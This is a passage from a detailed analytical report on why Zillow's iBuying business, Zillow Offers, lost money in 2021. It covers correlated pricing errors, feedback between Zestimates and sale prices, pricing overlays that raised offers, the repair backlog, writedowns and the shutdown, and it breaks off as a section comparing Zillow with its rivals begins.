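| 1,856 | 0.16% | $1.2 million | 3% | $22 million |
| 9,680 | 0.07% | $2.8 million | 3% | $116 million |

Across 100 homes, an error shared by all of them costs about four times as much as the independent errors combined, and across 9,680 homes it costs about 42 times as much. As a company buys more homes, its results therefore look more predictable in a calm market, but the amount it can lose when the market turns rises in proportion to its purchases.

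The $116 million illustrates how large a loss a modest shared mistake, half the size of the one in the lag example, can cause. It isn't an estimate of what happened at Zillow, which wrote down about $304 million that quarter.

Buying in several cities reduces the overall pricing error to the extent that their markets move separately. If Zillow had spread the 9,680 homes evenly across 25 markets, each with an independent 3 percent error, the average error would typically have been 0.6 percent and the total about $23 million. But mortgage rates and the pandemic affected the whole country, so a large part of the error would probably have been shared across markets.

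Zillow also expected to learn from its purchases. In February 2020, Barton said that each transaction "pumps data and learning into the machine and the people." Thousands of purchases could plausibly teach Zillow the price of a renovated bathroom, but they were much less likely to teach it when the market would turn. All the homes a company buys in one quarter experience the same market, so together they provide close to a single observation of how prices turn. Even 35 years of data contain only 140 quarters, and few of those include a sharp turn.

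### When valuations influence the prices they learn from

Buyers and sellers look up Zestimates before agreeing on a price, and Zillow later uses that price to update the Zestimate. An error in a Zestimate could therefore affect the sale price and feed back into the data.

Malik and Manzoor (2023), in *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?*, measured how Zestimates and sale prices affect each other. They used the changes in Zestimates caused by Zillow's algorithm updates to estimate the effect on sale prices. On average, raising a home's Zestimate by $10,000 raised its expected sale price by $1,500. When a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more.

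If sale prices absorb 15 percent of any error in the Zestimate, the feedback loop weakens quickly. For example, if every Zestimate in a neighborhood is $10,000 too high, sale prices rise by $1,500. If Zillow then retrains the model on those sales alone, its new estimates are $1,500 too high, which raises the next sale prices by only $225. Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model also produces no price bubbles, because sellers in it use other information too and temporary mistakes on different homes are unrelated.

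Their main concern is that feedback makes an algorithm look more accurate than it is. Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 if nobody had seen an estimate, but its Zestimate is $420,000. With 15 percent reliance, it sells for $403,000, and Zillow records an error of $17,000 instead of $20,000. With 50 percent reliance, it sells for $410,000, and the recorded error falls to $10,000, even though the estimate is just as wrong.

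As the recorded error shrinks, the website shows a narrower range around its estimate, and people trust the estimate more. In Malik and Manzoor's model, if nobody corrects for this, the process continues until everyone relies on the estimate completely. Sale prices then match it perfectly and have no connection to what buyers would otherwise have paid.

Zillow's own figures suggest that it may have been overconfident. Around the June 2021 update, the Zestimate's average error fell from 4.36 to 3.41 percent, yet the range that Zillow displayed widened from 22.7 to 24.7 percent of the home's value. Malik and Manzoor think that the earlier range was probably too narrow and that Zillow fixed it, but they note that this doesn't confirm their model. A company that buys homes could leave too little margin for mistakes if its measured accuracy is better than its real accuracy.

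*Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values* (Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues, 2024) argues that feedback from pricing software can push house prices steadily upward. In its simulation, errors in both directions raise prices. If the software undervalues a house, bidders who visit it pay the true price, and the software then raises its estimates for the neighborhood. If it overvalues a house, the seller gets the inflated price, and the neighbors come to expect higher prices too.

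The result depends on assuming that no house sells for less than its published estimate. The simulation also assumes a permanent seller's market. Bidding wars in 2021 may have come close to this for a while, but it is hard to reconcile with a measured reliance of 15 percent.

*Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (Arbuzov, Bei and Shvets, May 2026) finds a bias that doesn't require anyone to see the software's estimate. A seller usually takes the highest bid, which tends to be too high because of the winner's curse, and a model that learns from sale prices learns from these winning bids.

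Suppose that each bidder's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −σ and +σ, as a share of the home's value. With *n* independent bidders, the winning bid will on average exceed the value by:

σ × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

With two bidders and errors of up to 5 percent, the winner pays about $406,700 for a $400,000 house, or 1.7 percent too much. With ten bidders, the winner pays about $416,400, or 4.1 percent too much. If the next buyers treat that price as the house's value and add their own errors, the bias compounds. In one simulated neighborhood with fixed numbers of buyers and sellers, prices rose by about 4 percent per round on average, although no bidder was systematically optimistic.

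Arbuzov and colleagues connect this with the end of Zillow Offers, but their evidence comes from simulations. They acknowledge that the formula covers only the winning bid on a single house, and that they have no equivalent for the quantity that compounds in the simulation.

The argument is also difficult to apply to an iBuyer because the company resells to the highest bidder. It therefore wants to predict winning bids, and a model trained on them isn't biased for that purpose as long as competition stays the same. But a model that learned from houses with ten bidders would overestimate the resale price by about $9,700 if only two turned up. This is another case of distribution shift, and a cooling market would cause it in many homes at once.

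The best evidence that the Zestimate helps people comes from a 2025 study in *Marketing Science* by researchers at New York University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Toronto. Miller summarizes the results in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*. The researchers built a model of the market from data on more than 4,000 properties listed in Pittsburgh between February and October 2019, and compared outcomes with and without the Zestimate.

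The Zestimate raised sellers' profits by 4.2 percent on average and buyers' surplus, the benefit they get beyond what they pay, by 5.4 percent. Sellers had less doubt about what their homes were worth, so they could hold out for a buyer who really wanted the home. Poor neighborhoods gained most, even though the Zestimate tends to be less accurate there, because people there had been more uncertain about home values. Buyers' surplus rose by 8.3 percent in those neighborhoods, compared with 6 percent in rich ones.

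These findings don't rule out harmful feedback. The researchers assumed that the Zestimate was unbiased, so their model couldn't reveal a bias that builds up over time. They also left out bidding wars, which were common in 2021.

Evidence that the Zestimate helps households does not show that a company can safely buy homes at the estimated price. A family selling one house can weigh the Zestimate against an agent's advice and the bids it receives, and ignore the estimate if it looks wrong. A company that pays the estimate on thousands of homes bears the full cost of any error the estimates share.

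## Spring and summer 2021: Zillow raises its offers above its analysts' prices

Most of the people who have described what Zillow did next are anonymous. Current and former employees talked to The Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Business Insider after the business closed, and the *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* quotes five former employees, identified only by number. Two of them worked on pricing or forecasting: an acquisitions analyst who priced homes in the western United States, and a senior data scientist who forecast how many homes Zillow would buy.

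No court has tested their accounts. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2024) repeats the main allegations as background but makes no finding on whether they are true. The complaint borrows heavily from the press reports, and the same people may be sources for both, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Code red

Zillow bought 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021, well short of its plan. At a tense virtual meeting that spring, Joshua Swift, a senior vice president of Zillow Offers, said, "This is code red," according to a person who attended (Parker and Putzier, 2021, *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, The Wall Street Journal). Opendoor was increasing its lead over Zillow. It bought 8,494 homes in the second quarter, nearly 50 percent more than its previous record, according to its *OPEN Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021).

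Zillow's response was Project Ketchup, a pun on "catch up." The company openly promoted it to employees, giving them themed T-shirts, water bottles that looked like condiment containers, and bottles of Heinz. Accounts of when it began range from the start of 2021 to May or June. They may differ partly because some date the project from its announcement and others from when Zillow raised prices. One renovation manager heard about it on a company call in February or March, but said it "kicked in" in April.

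Zillow has confirmed the broad outline. Its finance chief, Allen Parker, told analysts in November, "We made a decision that we needed to increase our acquisition pace," as quoted in The Real Deal's *Humans vs machines*. In August, the chief executive, Rich Barton, had said on Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) that the company was "testing pricing elasticity," meaning how many more owners accept when the offer goes up. So investors knew that Zillow was making stronger offers. The employees' accounts explain how Zillow raised its offers and by how much.

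### How the add-ons worked

Zillow's analysts priced a home by entering its details in a spreadsheet and checking the software's figure against sales of comparable homes. Parker and Putzier reported that Zillow had coded automatic add-ons into its system, including a "gross pricing overlay" of up to 7 percent. An overlay is added after the model and the analysts have set a price, so this one could raise the offer on a $400,000 home by as much as $28,000.

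The data scientist remembered larger increases. In this account, the first gross pricing overlay came around the end of May and raised offers by about 4 percent on average. By July, the overlays together had raised offers by 7 to 8 percent on average nationwide, though the amount varied by market. The Journal reported 7 percent as a maximum, so either Zillow applied several overlays to the same offer or one of the two accounts is slightly wrong.

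The analyst knew the add-on as an OCS value, short for Offer Calibration System. It began appearing in the spreadsheet around March, and weekly emails told analysts not to be "alarmed" if their prices changed. The analyst could edit other entries in the spreadsheet but not this one.

At first, about 10 percent of offers had an OCS value, typically around $10,000. By the summer almost half did, and by September 90 percent did. The largest add-on the analyst remembered was $100,000. In another case, the analyst priced a home at $800,000 and the system added $75,000, or more than 9 percent.

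These recollections don't fully match the data scientist's. If only half of offers had an OCS value in the summer, and nothing else was raising prices, a national average of 7.5 percent would require an average add-on of 15 percent on those offers, or $60,000 on a $400,000 home. The data scientist described OCS as just one component of the gross pricing overlay, so the other components could explain the difference. Either way, the add-ons were large for a business that aimed to make no more than 2 percent on its resales while it grew.

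The higher offers may still have looked reasonable at the time. The homes Zillow resold in the second quarter returned 576 basis points before interest, far above its guardrail of plus or minus 200, and it had bought them for about 87 percent of their resale price. Paying 4 percent more would have cut the return to about 230 basis points, and paying 7.5 percent more would have cut it to about −80, which was still inside the guardrail. So managers aiming to break even could have chosen even the larger increase, as long as prices kept rising as fast as they had that winter and spring.

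Besides raising offers with overlays, Zillow cut its fee for some sellers and, according to two renovation managers, began covering repairs that it would normally have deducted from the offer. Karin and George Dorsett of Winter Springs, Florida, sold to Zillow in July for just over $450,000 and paid a fee of 0.1 percent. Local agents had suggested listing the house for $440,000, though they said it could sell for more, and one broker planned to charge a 5 percent commission. After that commission, the house would have had to sell for about $473,000 to match Zillow's offer.

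Abidemi Bolatiwa of Phoenix asked Opendoor and Zillow for offers on a house. Opendoor would have paid roughly $504,000. Zillow paid $531,300 in late September and listed the house ten days later for $505,900, according to Bloomberg's *Zillow's Zeal to Outbid for Homes Backfires in Flipping Fumble*. A few dollars more than Opendoor's offer would have won the house on price, but Zillow paid about $27,000 more. This is one sale, and reporters look for striking ones, but it shows how an automatic add-on can make a company overbid when it doesn't know its competitor's offer.

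### Purchases grow fivefold

| 2021 | Homes bought | Homes sold | Change in homes owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1,856 | 1,965 | −109 |
| Second quarter | 3,805 | 2,086 | +1,719 |
| Third quarter | 9,680 | 3,032 | +6,648 |

The third-quarter figures come from Michigan Public's reporting when the business closed. In August, Barton said Zillow was back on track to buy 5,000 homes a month.

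On that August call, Allen Parker credited the record second quarter to better pricing models, including the neural network version of the Zestimate. The shareholders allege that this was misleading and that the overlays were responsible. The timing weakens both explanations, because neither the new Zestimate nor the broad overlays that the data scientist described could have produced many completed purchases by the end of the quarter on June 30. The broad overlays began only around the end of May, Zillow launched the new Zestimate on June 15, and an owner who accepts an offer can take up to 90 days to close.

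The earlier OCS add-ons and the wider use of the Zestimate as a cash offer, which covered about 900,000 homes by June, could both have contributed. Opendoor was setting records too, so more owners may have wanted an instant sale that spring.

The third quarter fits the overlay explanation better. The value of homes Zillow had agreed to buy but not yet paid for rose from $511 million at the end of March to $1.2 billion at the end of June, and many of those purchases would have closed over the summer. The add-ons were also bigger and more common by then.

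In Phoenix, the median price Zillow paid rose 35 percent, from $351,000 in May to $475,000 in September, according to an analysis by Mike DelPrete that Parker and Putzier cite. That is much more than either the overlays or the market could explain, so Zillow must also have been buying larger or better-located homes. The increase therefore doesn't measure how much Zillow overpaid.

### Who overrode whom

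The employees and the company disagree about whether people or software set the high prices.

On one account, executives overrode the model. The data scientist said Zillow raised offers by adding the overlays to the spreadsheet's price, not by changing its algorithms. A renovation manager in the Southeast said local managers described the overpayment as deliberate and ordered by Zillow's leadership to win market share. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed employees, competitors and business partners, and also concluded that bad data and faulty code were not to blame. If this account is right, hiring more analysts would have made no difference, because more senior people were already overruling the staff who checked prices. Zillow would have needed someone who could refuse a price increase and who wasn't responsible for meeting the purchase target.

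The acquisitions analyst thought software was overriding the analysts, and that the OCS value reflected what Zillow's machine-learning team expected the home's price to be in 60 to 90 days. The analyst could give no specific basis for this belief, but the machine-learning team did defend the numbers as its own. If the analyst is right, Zillow's human review came too early, because software changed prices after the company's more than 100 pricing analysts had finished with them. Someone would have needed to see the final offer and be able to reject it.

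Zillow's own explanation is that its forecasts were wrong. "We have been unable to predict future pricing," Barton said on the November call (Zillow Group), describing errors in both directions. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2022) also thought Zillow had overpaid because it believed its own inflated numbers. If so, reviewers might not have helped much, because comparing a home with recent sales can show that an estimate of its current value is wrong, but not what buyers will pay in four months. Buying fewer homes would have protected Zillow better than checking each one more carefully.

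These accounts overlap. Managers believed that the model was underestimating price growth, and an overlay is a crude way to correct that. If they added 7 percent because they expected prices to end up 7 percent higher than the model predicted, then the overlay was itself a forecast, and it would be true both that executives overrode the model and that the forecast was wrong. Allen Parker combined the two explanations in November, when he said Zillow had decided to buy faster while its forecasting process wasn't keeping up with rising prices.

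An overlay can also correct the same error twice. Suppose the model's forecasts are 5 percent too low, so managers add 5 percent. If engineers then fix the model and nobody removes the overlay, offers end up 5 percent too high. Zillow updated the Zestimate in June to respond faster to the market, and it added more overlays between May and July, according to the data scientist. Zillow may have corrected the same error twice, depending on how much the update affected final offers, which none of the employees explained.

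According to the analyst, the overlays spread to 90 percent of offers by September and continued until November. The data scientist, who says Zillow got on pace to meet its purchase target around August, also didn't think it had removed them after catching up. The overlays should have shrunk as growth slowed if they were a forecast of price growth, or once Zillow was on pace if they were a way to meet the target. They seem more like a temporary measure that nobody had been told to end than like either plan working as intended.

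Redfin, by contrast, began lowering its offers in March because it expected price growth to slow that summer, its chief executive said on a call reported by RealTrends (2021).

### The warnings

Several employees say they raised concerns while Zillow was still buying. The acquisitions analyst told a manager that the OCS value was "screwing the value" of homes, and the manager never followed up. As the add-ons grew, other analysts complained to the machine-learning team in a Slack channel. The analyst said the team was "completely adamant" that the software was working and the values were correct. The data scientist asked a superior whether anyone was worried about overpaying. The superior replied that someone else was making the decisions and that Zillow was willing to take more risk.

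Zillow also asked the analyst to review homes that hadn't sold after 60 or 90 days. The analyst always concluded that the home would have sold at the analyst's own price, but that the OCS value had made it too expensive.

This is suggestive, but the reviews were a poor test of the overlays. They covered only homes that had failed to sell, so they would have turned up overpriced homes even if the overlays were right on average. The accuracy check that Zillow's executives had cited in February and March had the opposite bias, because it covered only homes whose owners had turned Zillow down. The analyst also had a personal stake, since Zillow judged analysts partly on the accuracy of their valuations and the overlays were hurting that score.

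A fairer review would have taken every home bought in a given month and compared its resale price, or its current asking price if it was unsold, with the price before and after the overlay. By midsummer, Zillow had the data to do this for the earliest OCS offers.

The warnings failed for several reasons. The analysts had no power over the last step in pricing and could only object to it. Their objections on Slack went to the team that was defending the numbers. And once management had decided to pay more, reports of high offers sounded like confirmation that the plan was working. According to the complaint, former employees told Bloomberg that managers gave roughly this answer. Inman reported that an accountant had told Business Insider that management was largely unconcerned even as more homes sold at a loss, because the plan was partly to lose some money up front to gain market share.

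In April and May, the managers had some evidence for raising offers. Zillow had just missed its purchase target because its offers were too low, and its homes kept reselling for more than expected. An analyst who said offers were too high was predicting a change in the market that hadn't yet appeared in Zillow's results.

### Daily purchases, delayed profits

The data scientist's team updated a dashboard called Goals Pacing every day. It showed how many owners had asked for an offer, how many offers Zillow had made, how many owners had accepted before and after the inspection, and how many purchases had closed, all compared with the targets. All Zillow Offers executives had access, and the data scientist knew from their questions that at least two senior managers checked it. About 50 people discussed the numbers at monthly planning meetings.

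If Zillow raised its offers, it could see more acceptances within a week, but the effect on profit took months to appear. The median home it sold in October had taken 84 days to resell, up from about 50 in March, according to a Bloomberg analysis of property records. At October's pace, if an owner accepted an offer on June 1 and the sale closed 30 days later, Zillow would not have learned until late September what it made on the home. It was buying about 105 homes a day in the third quarter, so it would have bought nearly 9,000 more during those 84 days.

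The August earnings call shows how misleading this delay could be. Zillow reported a record 3,805 purchases and a return of 576 basis points for the quarter, but the return came from the 2,086 homes it resold, most of which it had probably priced before the broad overlays began. Reporting the two figures together made it look as if Zillow could buy twice as many homes and still make money on each one. Barton said he was more confident in the business than he had been a quarter earlier.

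A falling return would not have raised an immediate alarm either, because Zillow wanted returns to fall. Barton told investors to expect them to move back toward the guardrail in the second half of the year. A drop from 576 basis points to 100 would have looked like success, even if the homes Zillow had yet to sell were heading for −600.

Zillow did have some faster evidence about prices. The data scientist said the company tracked how much homes appreciated between the offer and the closing, and managers had used this measure to conclude that the model was underestimating growth. The same measure should have shown a slowdown within weeks.

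Asking prices were also available sooner than resale prices. Richard Flor sold Zillow a rental house in Tolleson, Arizona, in September for about $412,000, and Bloomberg reported that Zillow listed it two weeks later for $387,000. Zillow's staff or software had already valued the house at less than the company had just paid. DelPrete said that Zillow seemed to be making decisions "two to three months too late relative to the market," which is about how long it took to resell a home.

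Barton's price tests would have faced the same delay. Zillow could see within days how owners responded, but to judge the extra purchases it had to wait for the resales and compare them with those of similar homes bought without an increase. By September, if the analyst's figure is right, only one offer in ten had no increase, which left few homes for comparison.

### When three in four owners accept

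The daily dashboard showed the share of homes Zillow bought among those whose owners asked for an offer, which could have served as an early warning. A Zillow employee in southern California told Business Insider that the share was 74 percent, while executives had wanted 50 to 60 percent. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee said, according to Inman. Zillow declined to comment.

This claim comes from one employee, and it is hard to reconcile with Barton's statement in November that only about 10 percent of serious sellers who asked for an offer had sold to Zillow. The employee was probably counting something else, because even the intended 50 to 60 percent is far above Barton's figure. The 74 percent may cover only owners who had gone as far as an inspection, or only one region in one summer, while Barton was describing the business's whole history.

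However the acceptance rate is calculated, a sharp rise in it should worry a buyer. Owners know what their neighbors' homes are selling for, and in the summer of 2021 most could find an ordinary buyer within a month. If three in four choose the instant offer anyway, it most likely beats what they expect from the market. The rise could have a harmless cause, such as better service or closer screening of requests, but those don't usually change much in a few months, and Zillow knew it had just raised its prices.

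The example of 100 homes from the section on adverse selection shows how much the extra acceptances can cost. Half the homes are worth $380,000 and half $420,000. When the company offered $400,000, 50 owners accepted and it overpaid by $600,000. Suppose a 7 percent overlay raises the offer to $428,000 and 74 owners accept, 47 with $380,000 homes and 27 with $420,000 homes.

| | Offer of $400,000 | Offer of $428,000 |
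|---|---|---|
| Owners who accept | 50 | 74 |
| Average value of homes bought | $388,000 | $394,600 |
| Average overpayment | $12,000 | $33,400 |
| Total overpayment | $600,000 | $2.47 million |

The higher offer improves the mix of homes because it attracts more owners of better ones, and adverse selection gets milder as acceptance approaches 100 percent. But the company loses far more money, mostly because it pays an extra $28,000 to each of the 50 owners who would have sold for $400,000. The overlay brings in 24 more homes and adds $1.87 million to the total overpayment, or about $78,000 for each additional home.

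If prices rise 7 percent before the company resells, most of that loss disappears, and Zillow was roughly betting on this. The acceptance rate can show within days that the company is paying more than owners think their homes are worth, though not whether such a bet will succeed. But on a dashboard built to track purchases against a target, a jump in acceptances looked like progress.

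## Autumn 2021: the backlog, the pause and the writedown

### Repairs become the bottleneck

By the third quarter of 2021, Zillow was buying about three times as many homes as it sold. Its capacity to repair and resell homes had fallen far behind its buying. At that quarter's pace, selling the roughly 9,800 homes it owned at the end of September would have taken almost ten months.

The *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* alleges that Zillow caused much of this itself. Zillow deducted repair costs from its final offers, so cheaper repairs let it offer owners more. In April or May it cut contractors' pay by about 20 percent, according to a former employee who had left in March and heard about the cut from colleagues. The former employee later worked for one of Zillow's contractors and found Zillow's rates well below the market. A contractor in southern California told Business Insider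 that Redfin paid $2.25 a foot for painting, while Zillow paid $1.35.

Zillow also did less work on each home. It sorted homes into three grades, and the lowest, called Zero Scope, allowed little more than touching up the paint. A renovation manager in the Southeast said Zillow put about 40 percent of its homes in this grade in early 2021 and 50 to 60 percent by midsummer. Another manager, covering parts of the Southwest, said the average repair bill fell from $8,000–$10,000 to about $4,500.

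The second manager's own team had proposed these cuts after deciding that some repairs did nothing to help a house sell, and lighter repairs should also take less time. But the cuts made the work unattractive to contractors. Crews used to a few large jobs at a time now had to handle dozens of small ones a month, each worth a few thousand dollars, over a wider area. Many contractors turned Zillow down, some because the finished houses looked unprofessional. They had to give a reason when they declined, so Zillow should have known that its rates were a problem.

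In the Southeast manager's market, about 300 homes were normally under renovation. By June about 700 were waiting for work, and by September about 1,000. The June figure looks high for a single market, since Zillow owned only 3,142 homes nationwide at the end of that month. The manager may have been counting a wider region, or homes that Zillow had not finished buying, but the growth in the backlog fits the national numbers.

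In the Southwest, the number of homes arriving for repair jumped from 70 or 80 a month to 300, starting in July. Suppose contractors there could finish 100 a month. The queue would then grow by 200 homes a month, and after three months a newly bought house would wait six months for its turn:

waiting time in months = homes in the queue ÷ homes finished per month

A long wait adds to the holding cost and undermines the price forecast, which covered only the next three to six months. A house that waits six months for a painter will sell after that period ends.

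Zillow gave a different explanation for the backlog. Its chief operating officer, Jeremy Wacksman, said the company was working in "a labor- and supply-constrained economy," Builder reported. A Zillow employee in southern California told Business Insider that most of the labor trouble came from Project Ketchup, the company's drive to buy more homes. Both could be right, because a shortage raises the going rate for painters and roofers, and Zillow had just lowered what it paid them. On Zillow's earnings call in November, the finance chief, Allen Parker, blamed the industry's labor shortage but also admitted that Zillow had overestimated how quickly it could expand.

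Zillow completed 39 percent more renovations in the fourth quarter than in the third, so the labor shortage was not a hard limit on how many it could complete. It is unclear whether Zillow had to pay contractors more to do so.

### From the pause to the closure

On October 4, stock analysts at RBC Capital Markets looked at how often Zillow was cutting its asking prices in Phoenix and warned that the company still had many homes it had overpaid for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) dated the first sign of trouble later, to October 17.

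On October 17, Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop signing contracts to buy homes for the rest of the year. Zillow confirmed this the next day, citing a renovation backlog and limited operational capacity. Its main share class fell 9 percent.

Two weeks later, on November 1, news outlets reported evidence that Zillow had overpaid for homes. An analysis by KeyBanc Capital Markets found that Zillow was asking less than it had paid for 66 percent of its homes, with an average discount of 4.5 percent. The share was 93 percent in Phoenix and 94 percent in San Diego.

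KeyBanc's 66 percent is only a rough guide to how many homes would lose money. Overpriced homes stay on the market longest, so a count of current listings overrepresents them. But an asking price slightly above the purchase price may not cover repairs and selling costs, so some of the remaining third would probably lose money too.

Later on November 1, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. Those homes were about 70 percent of the ones it owned. On November 2, Zillow's board decided to close Zillow Offers. About 2,000 of Zillow's roughly 8,000 employees would lose their jobs. Zillow's *Notice Pursuant to WARN Act* (2021), a layoff warning sent to Colorado officials, scheduled the first cuts in that state for January 3, 2022.

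According to the complaint, the shares fell 38 percent in three trading days, from a close of $105.72 on October 29 to $65.86 on November 3.

### Why Zillow recorded losses on homes it hadn't sold

A company has to take a writedown as soon as it expects a loss, instead of waiting for the sale. On Zillow Group's call, Parker explained that Zillow compared the cost of its homes, including repairs, with their expected selling price minus selling costs.

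Suppose Zillow paid $420,000 for a house and spent $5,000 on repairs. It now expects to sell the house for $410,000 and pay $13,000 in selling costs, which leaves $397,000. Zillow writes the house down from $425,000 to $397,000 and records a loss of $28,000. If the house later sells for $410,000, Zillow records no further loss.

In this example, the house will sell for $10,000 less than Zillow paid, but the writedown is almost three times that amount because it also includes repairs and selling costs. A writedown is therefore a poor measure of how much a company overpaid for its homes.

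Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter, which was about 7.5 percent of their cost, or $31,000 per home. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* list the homes at $3.76 billion after the writedown. In the release announcing the closure, Zillow (2021) said it expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

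The home-buying segment as a whole lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter:

| Homes segment, third quarter of 2021 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,186 |
| Cost of the homes sold, and related costs | −1,119 |
| Writedown | −304 |
| Sales and marketing, including the cost of selling and holding homes | −107 |
| Technology and administration | −63 |
| Interest, less other income | −15 |
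| Loss before tax | −422 |

The segment's $422 million loss includes the $304 million writedown. Without the writedown, the segment would still have lost about $117 million. It had also sold fewer homes than planned because of the repair backlog, and revenue was at least $200 million below the company's forecast.

### Checking the size of the loss

If Zillow lost 5 to 7 percent on all its homes, as it forecast for its fourth-quarter sales, the total loss would give a rough check on the writedowns.

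Zillow owned about 9,800 homes and had contracts to buy about 8,200 more. At $400,000 each, those 18,000 homes come to $7.2 billion, and 5 to 7 percent of that is $360 million to $504 million. The writedowns that Zillow had taken or expected total $544 million to $569 million, or nearly 8 percent of the $7.2 billion.

The estimates are close, and several things could explain the gap. The homes Zillow owned had cost about $415,000 each, including repairs, and using that figure raises the top of the range to $523 million. Zillow also included some overhead in the cost of its homes but left indirect costs out when it calculated its return.

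Another possible reason is that the writedowns excluded homes that Zillow expected to sell at a profit. Suppose one home will lose $30,000 and another will gain $10,000. The average loss is $10,000 per home. But if Zillow tested each home separately, it would write down the first by $30,000 and leave the second alone, for an average writedown of $15,000. Zillow may also have allowed for discounts to investors who bought many homes at once.

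These figures don't include the cost of shutting down. Zillow expected to spend a further $175 million to $230 million on severance, ending contracts and similar items.

### Why the buying continued

The October pause applied only to new contracts. Zillow said it would still buy homes from owners who had already accepted an offer, and those purchases could take up to 90 days to close.

Zillow began the fourth quarter with about 9,800 homes, sold 8,353 and ended with about 10,000. It must therefore have bought about 8,600 homes that quarter, nearly as many as in the previous quarter, which was a record. According to Zillow's *Annual Report on Form 10-K*, the last purchases, worth $108.7 million, closed by the end of January 2022. Zillow had estimated in November that it would lose about $30,000 on each home it still had to buy.

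Zillow's contract figures imply that it agreed to buy about 15,000 homes in the third quarter, or 5,000 a month, which meant it reached its long-term target just before it paused buying. At the end of June, it had about $1.2 billion of homes under contract, or about 3,000 at $400,000 each. Over the next three months it bought 9,680 homes and still had about 8,200 under contract at the end of September.

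The Southwest manager quoted in the complaint remembered a monthly call, probably in July or August, when employees asked Barton about the backlog and he mentioned slowing or stopping purchases to clear it. This is one person's uncertain memory, but the manager also said that executives could see the backlog growing in an internal database that Zillow updated almost continuously. At 5,000 contracts a month, Zillow would have agreed to buy about 12,000 fewer homes if it had paused on August 1 instead of in mid-October.

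### The executives' reasons for closing

An analyst on the November call pointed out that most indexes showed house prices still rising, and asked whether the market or Zillow's forecasts had gone wrong. The forecasts had gone wrong. Parker said the market was still strong but price growth had slowed sharply, leaving Zillow with homes that had cost more than it expected to sell them for. Zillow had lost hundreds of millions of dollars although national house prices had not fallen.

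Barton thought Zillow could fix its forecasting in most markets, and its repair problems too. He worried more about how much capital the business would need. It had to grow much larger to offer competitive prices and still make money, and he talked about what would happen at 10 or 20 times its current size. When Zillow put its new, larger estimates of forecasting error into its financial model, the result was a high likelihood that the business would eventually put the whole company at risk.

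According to its September accounts, Zillow held homes that had cost about $4.1 billion. With ten times as many homes, a 7 percent loss would be about $2.8 billion, most of the $3.2 billion that Zillow held in cash and investments. With 20 times as many, the loss would be $5.7 billion, nearly all of its shareholders' equity. Barton said the company had come to look like a "leveraged housing trader."

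Volatility was a problem even if the company survived. In a letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow called further growth "too volatile to our earnings and operations." Repair delays added to the volatility by exposing each home to price changes for longer. Barton also worried about Zillow's reputation, because some of the many owners who didn't sell to it came away annoyed.

The argument about capital is persuasive if errors as large as those of 2021 are likely to recur. Barton said it would be naive to assume they were not, after a pandemic that froze the market and then a record boom within three and a half years. But Zillow had chosen to raise its offers that summer. To the extent that this choice caused the loss, Zillow could have avoided a repeat without better forecasts.

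### What the homes finally sold for

The sell-off went better than Zillow had expected. Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it had sold 8,353 homes in the fourth quarter, compared with the 5,000 it had expected, and that resale prices were higher than forecast. It wrote down another $93 million instead of the expected $240 million to $265 million. The annual report gives total writedowns of $407.9 million for the year, which implies about $104 million for the fourth quarter. Either fourth-quarter figure is less than half of the forecast.

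Before interest, Zillow still lost an average of $24,738, or 6.2 percent, on each home it sold that quarter, in the middle of the range it had predicted. But that loss is measured from what the homes originally cost, and Zillow had already recorded most of it in the third quarter.

The filings allow an estimate of how the sale prices compared with the written-down values. The total loss on the 8,353 homes was about $207 million. Of the $407.9 million that Zillow wrote down during 2021, $211 million was for homes it still owned at the end of the year, so the other $197 million was for homes it had sold. That leaves about $10 million of new losses. The total loss also includes about $25 million that Zillow spent on holding these homes while they were for sale, a cost that Parker's description of the writedown doesn't include. Before that expense, the homes brought in roughly $15 million more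 than their value in the accounts, after selling costs. This is about half of 1 percent of the sale proceeds, averaged across homes Zillow had written down and homes it hadn't.

The last 10,000 homes seem to have done better. Zillow's *Form 10-Q* for September 2022 lists no remaining assets in the home-buying business, which had lost $13 million after tax in the first nine months of the year. The full-year loss was apparently about the same, since Real Estate News (2023) reported a net loss of $101 million for the whole company, of which $88 million came from the businesses it kept. The $13 million loss includes interest, holding costs and any other running expenses that the writedowns didn't cover, so the homes almost certainly sold for more than their written-down value, by enough to pay for most of those expenses.

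Zillow also left the business at a good time. By early February 2022, it had sold or agreed to sell more than 85 percent of the homes it expected to resell during the closure. Mortgage rates then nearly doubled in the first half of the year and home sales slowed, as Zillow (2023) told shareholders.

The writedowns made up less than half of the $881 million that the home-buying segment lost before tax in 2021. Most of the rest was spent on selling and holding homes, staff, marketing and interest, along with $71 million in severance and other costs of shutting down the business.

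Zillow calculated that its writedowns for the second half of 2021 were $160 million below the middle of its November forecast. Spread over 18,000 homes, that is about $8,900 each, or 2 percent of a $400,000 house. Zillow's estimate of what its homes would bring in therefore moved about 2 percent in three months, as much as the guardrail allowed in either direction. This supports Barton's point that prices were hard to forecast, although Zillow may also have been deliberately cautious in November, when it had to sell thousands of homes quickly.

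## What caused the loss: the explanations tested against rivals' results

People mostly blame Zillow's loss on one of five things: unpredictable house prices, deliberate overpayment to gain market share, adverse selection, a repair operation that couldn't keep up, or margins too thin to absorb any mistake. More than one of these explanations can be true. The results of Opendoor, Offerpad and RedfinNow can be used to test them, because these companies were buying similar homes at the same time with similar tools.

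### The five explanations

Zillow's executives said house prices were too hard to forecast. The best evidence for this is how fast the results on its homes changed, from a 5.8 percent return before interest in the second quarter of 2021 to a 6.2 percent loss in the fourth. Zillow's data also contained no boom like the one it was trying to forecast. However, every iBuyer faced the same prices, and no other large one closed that autumn.

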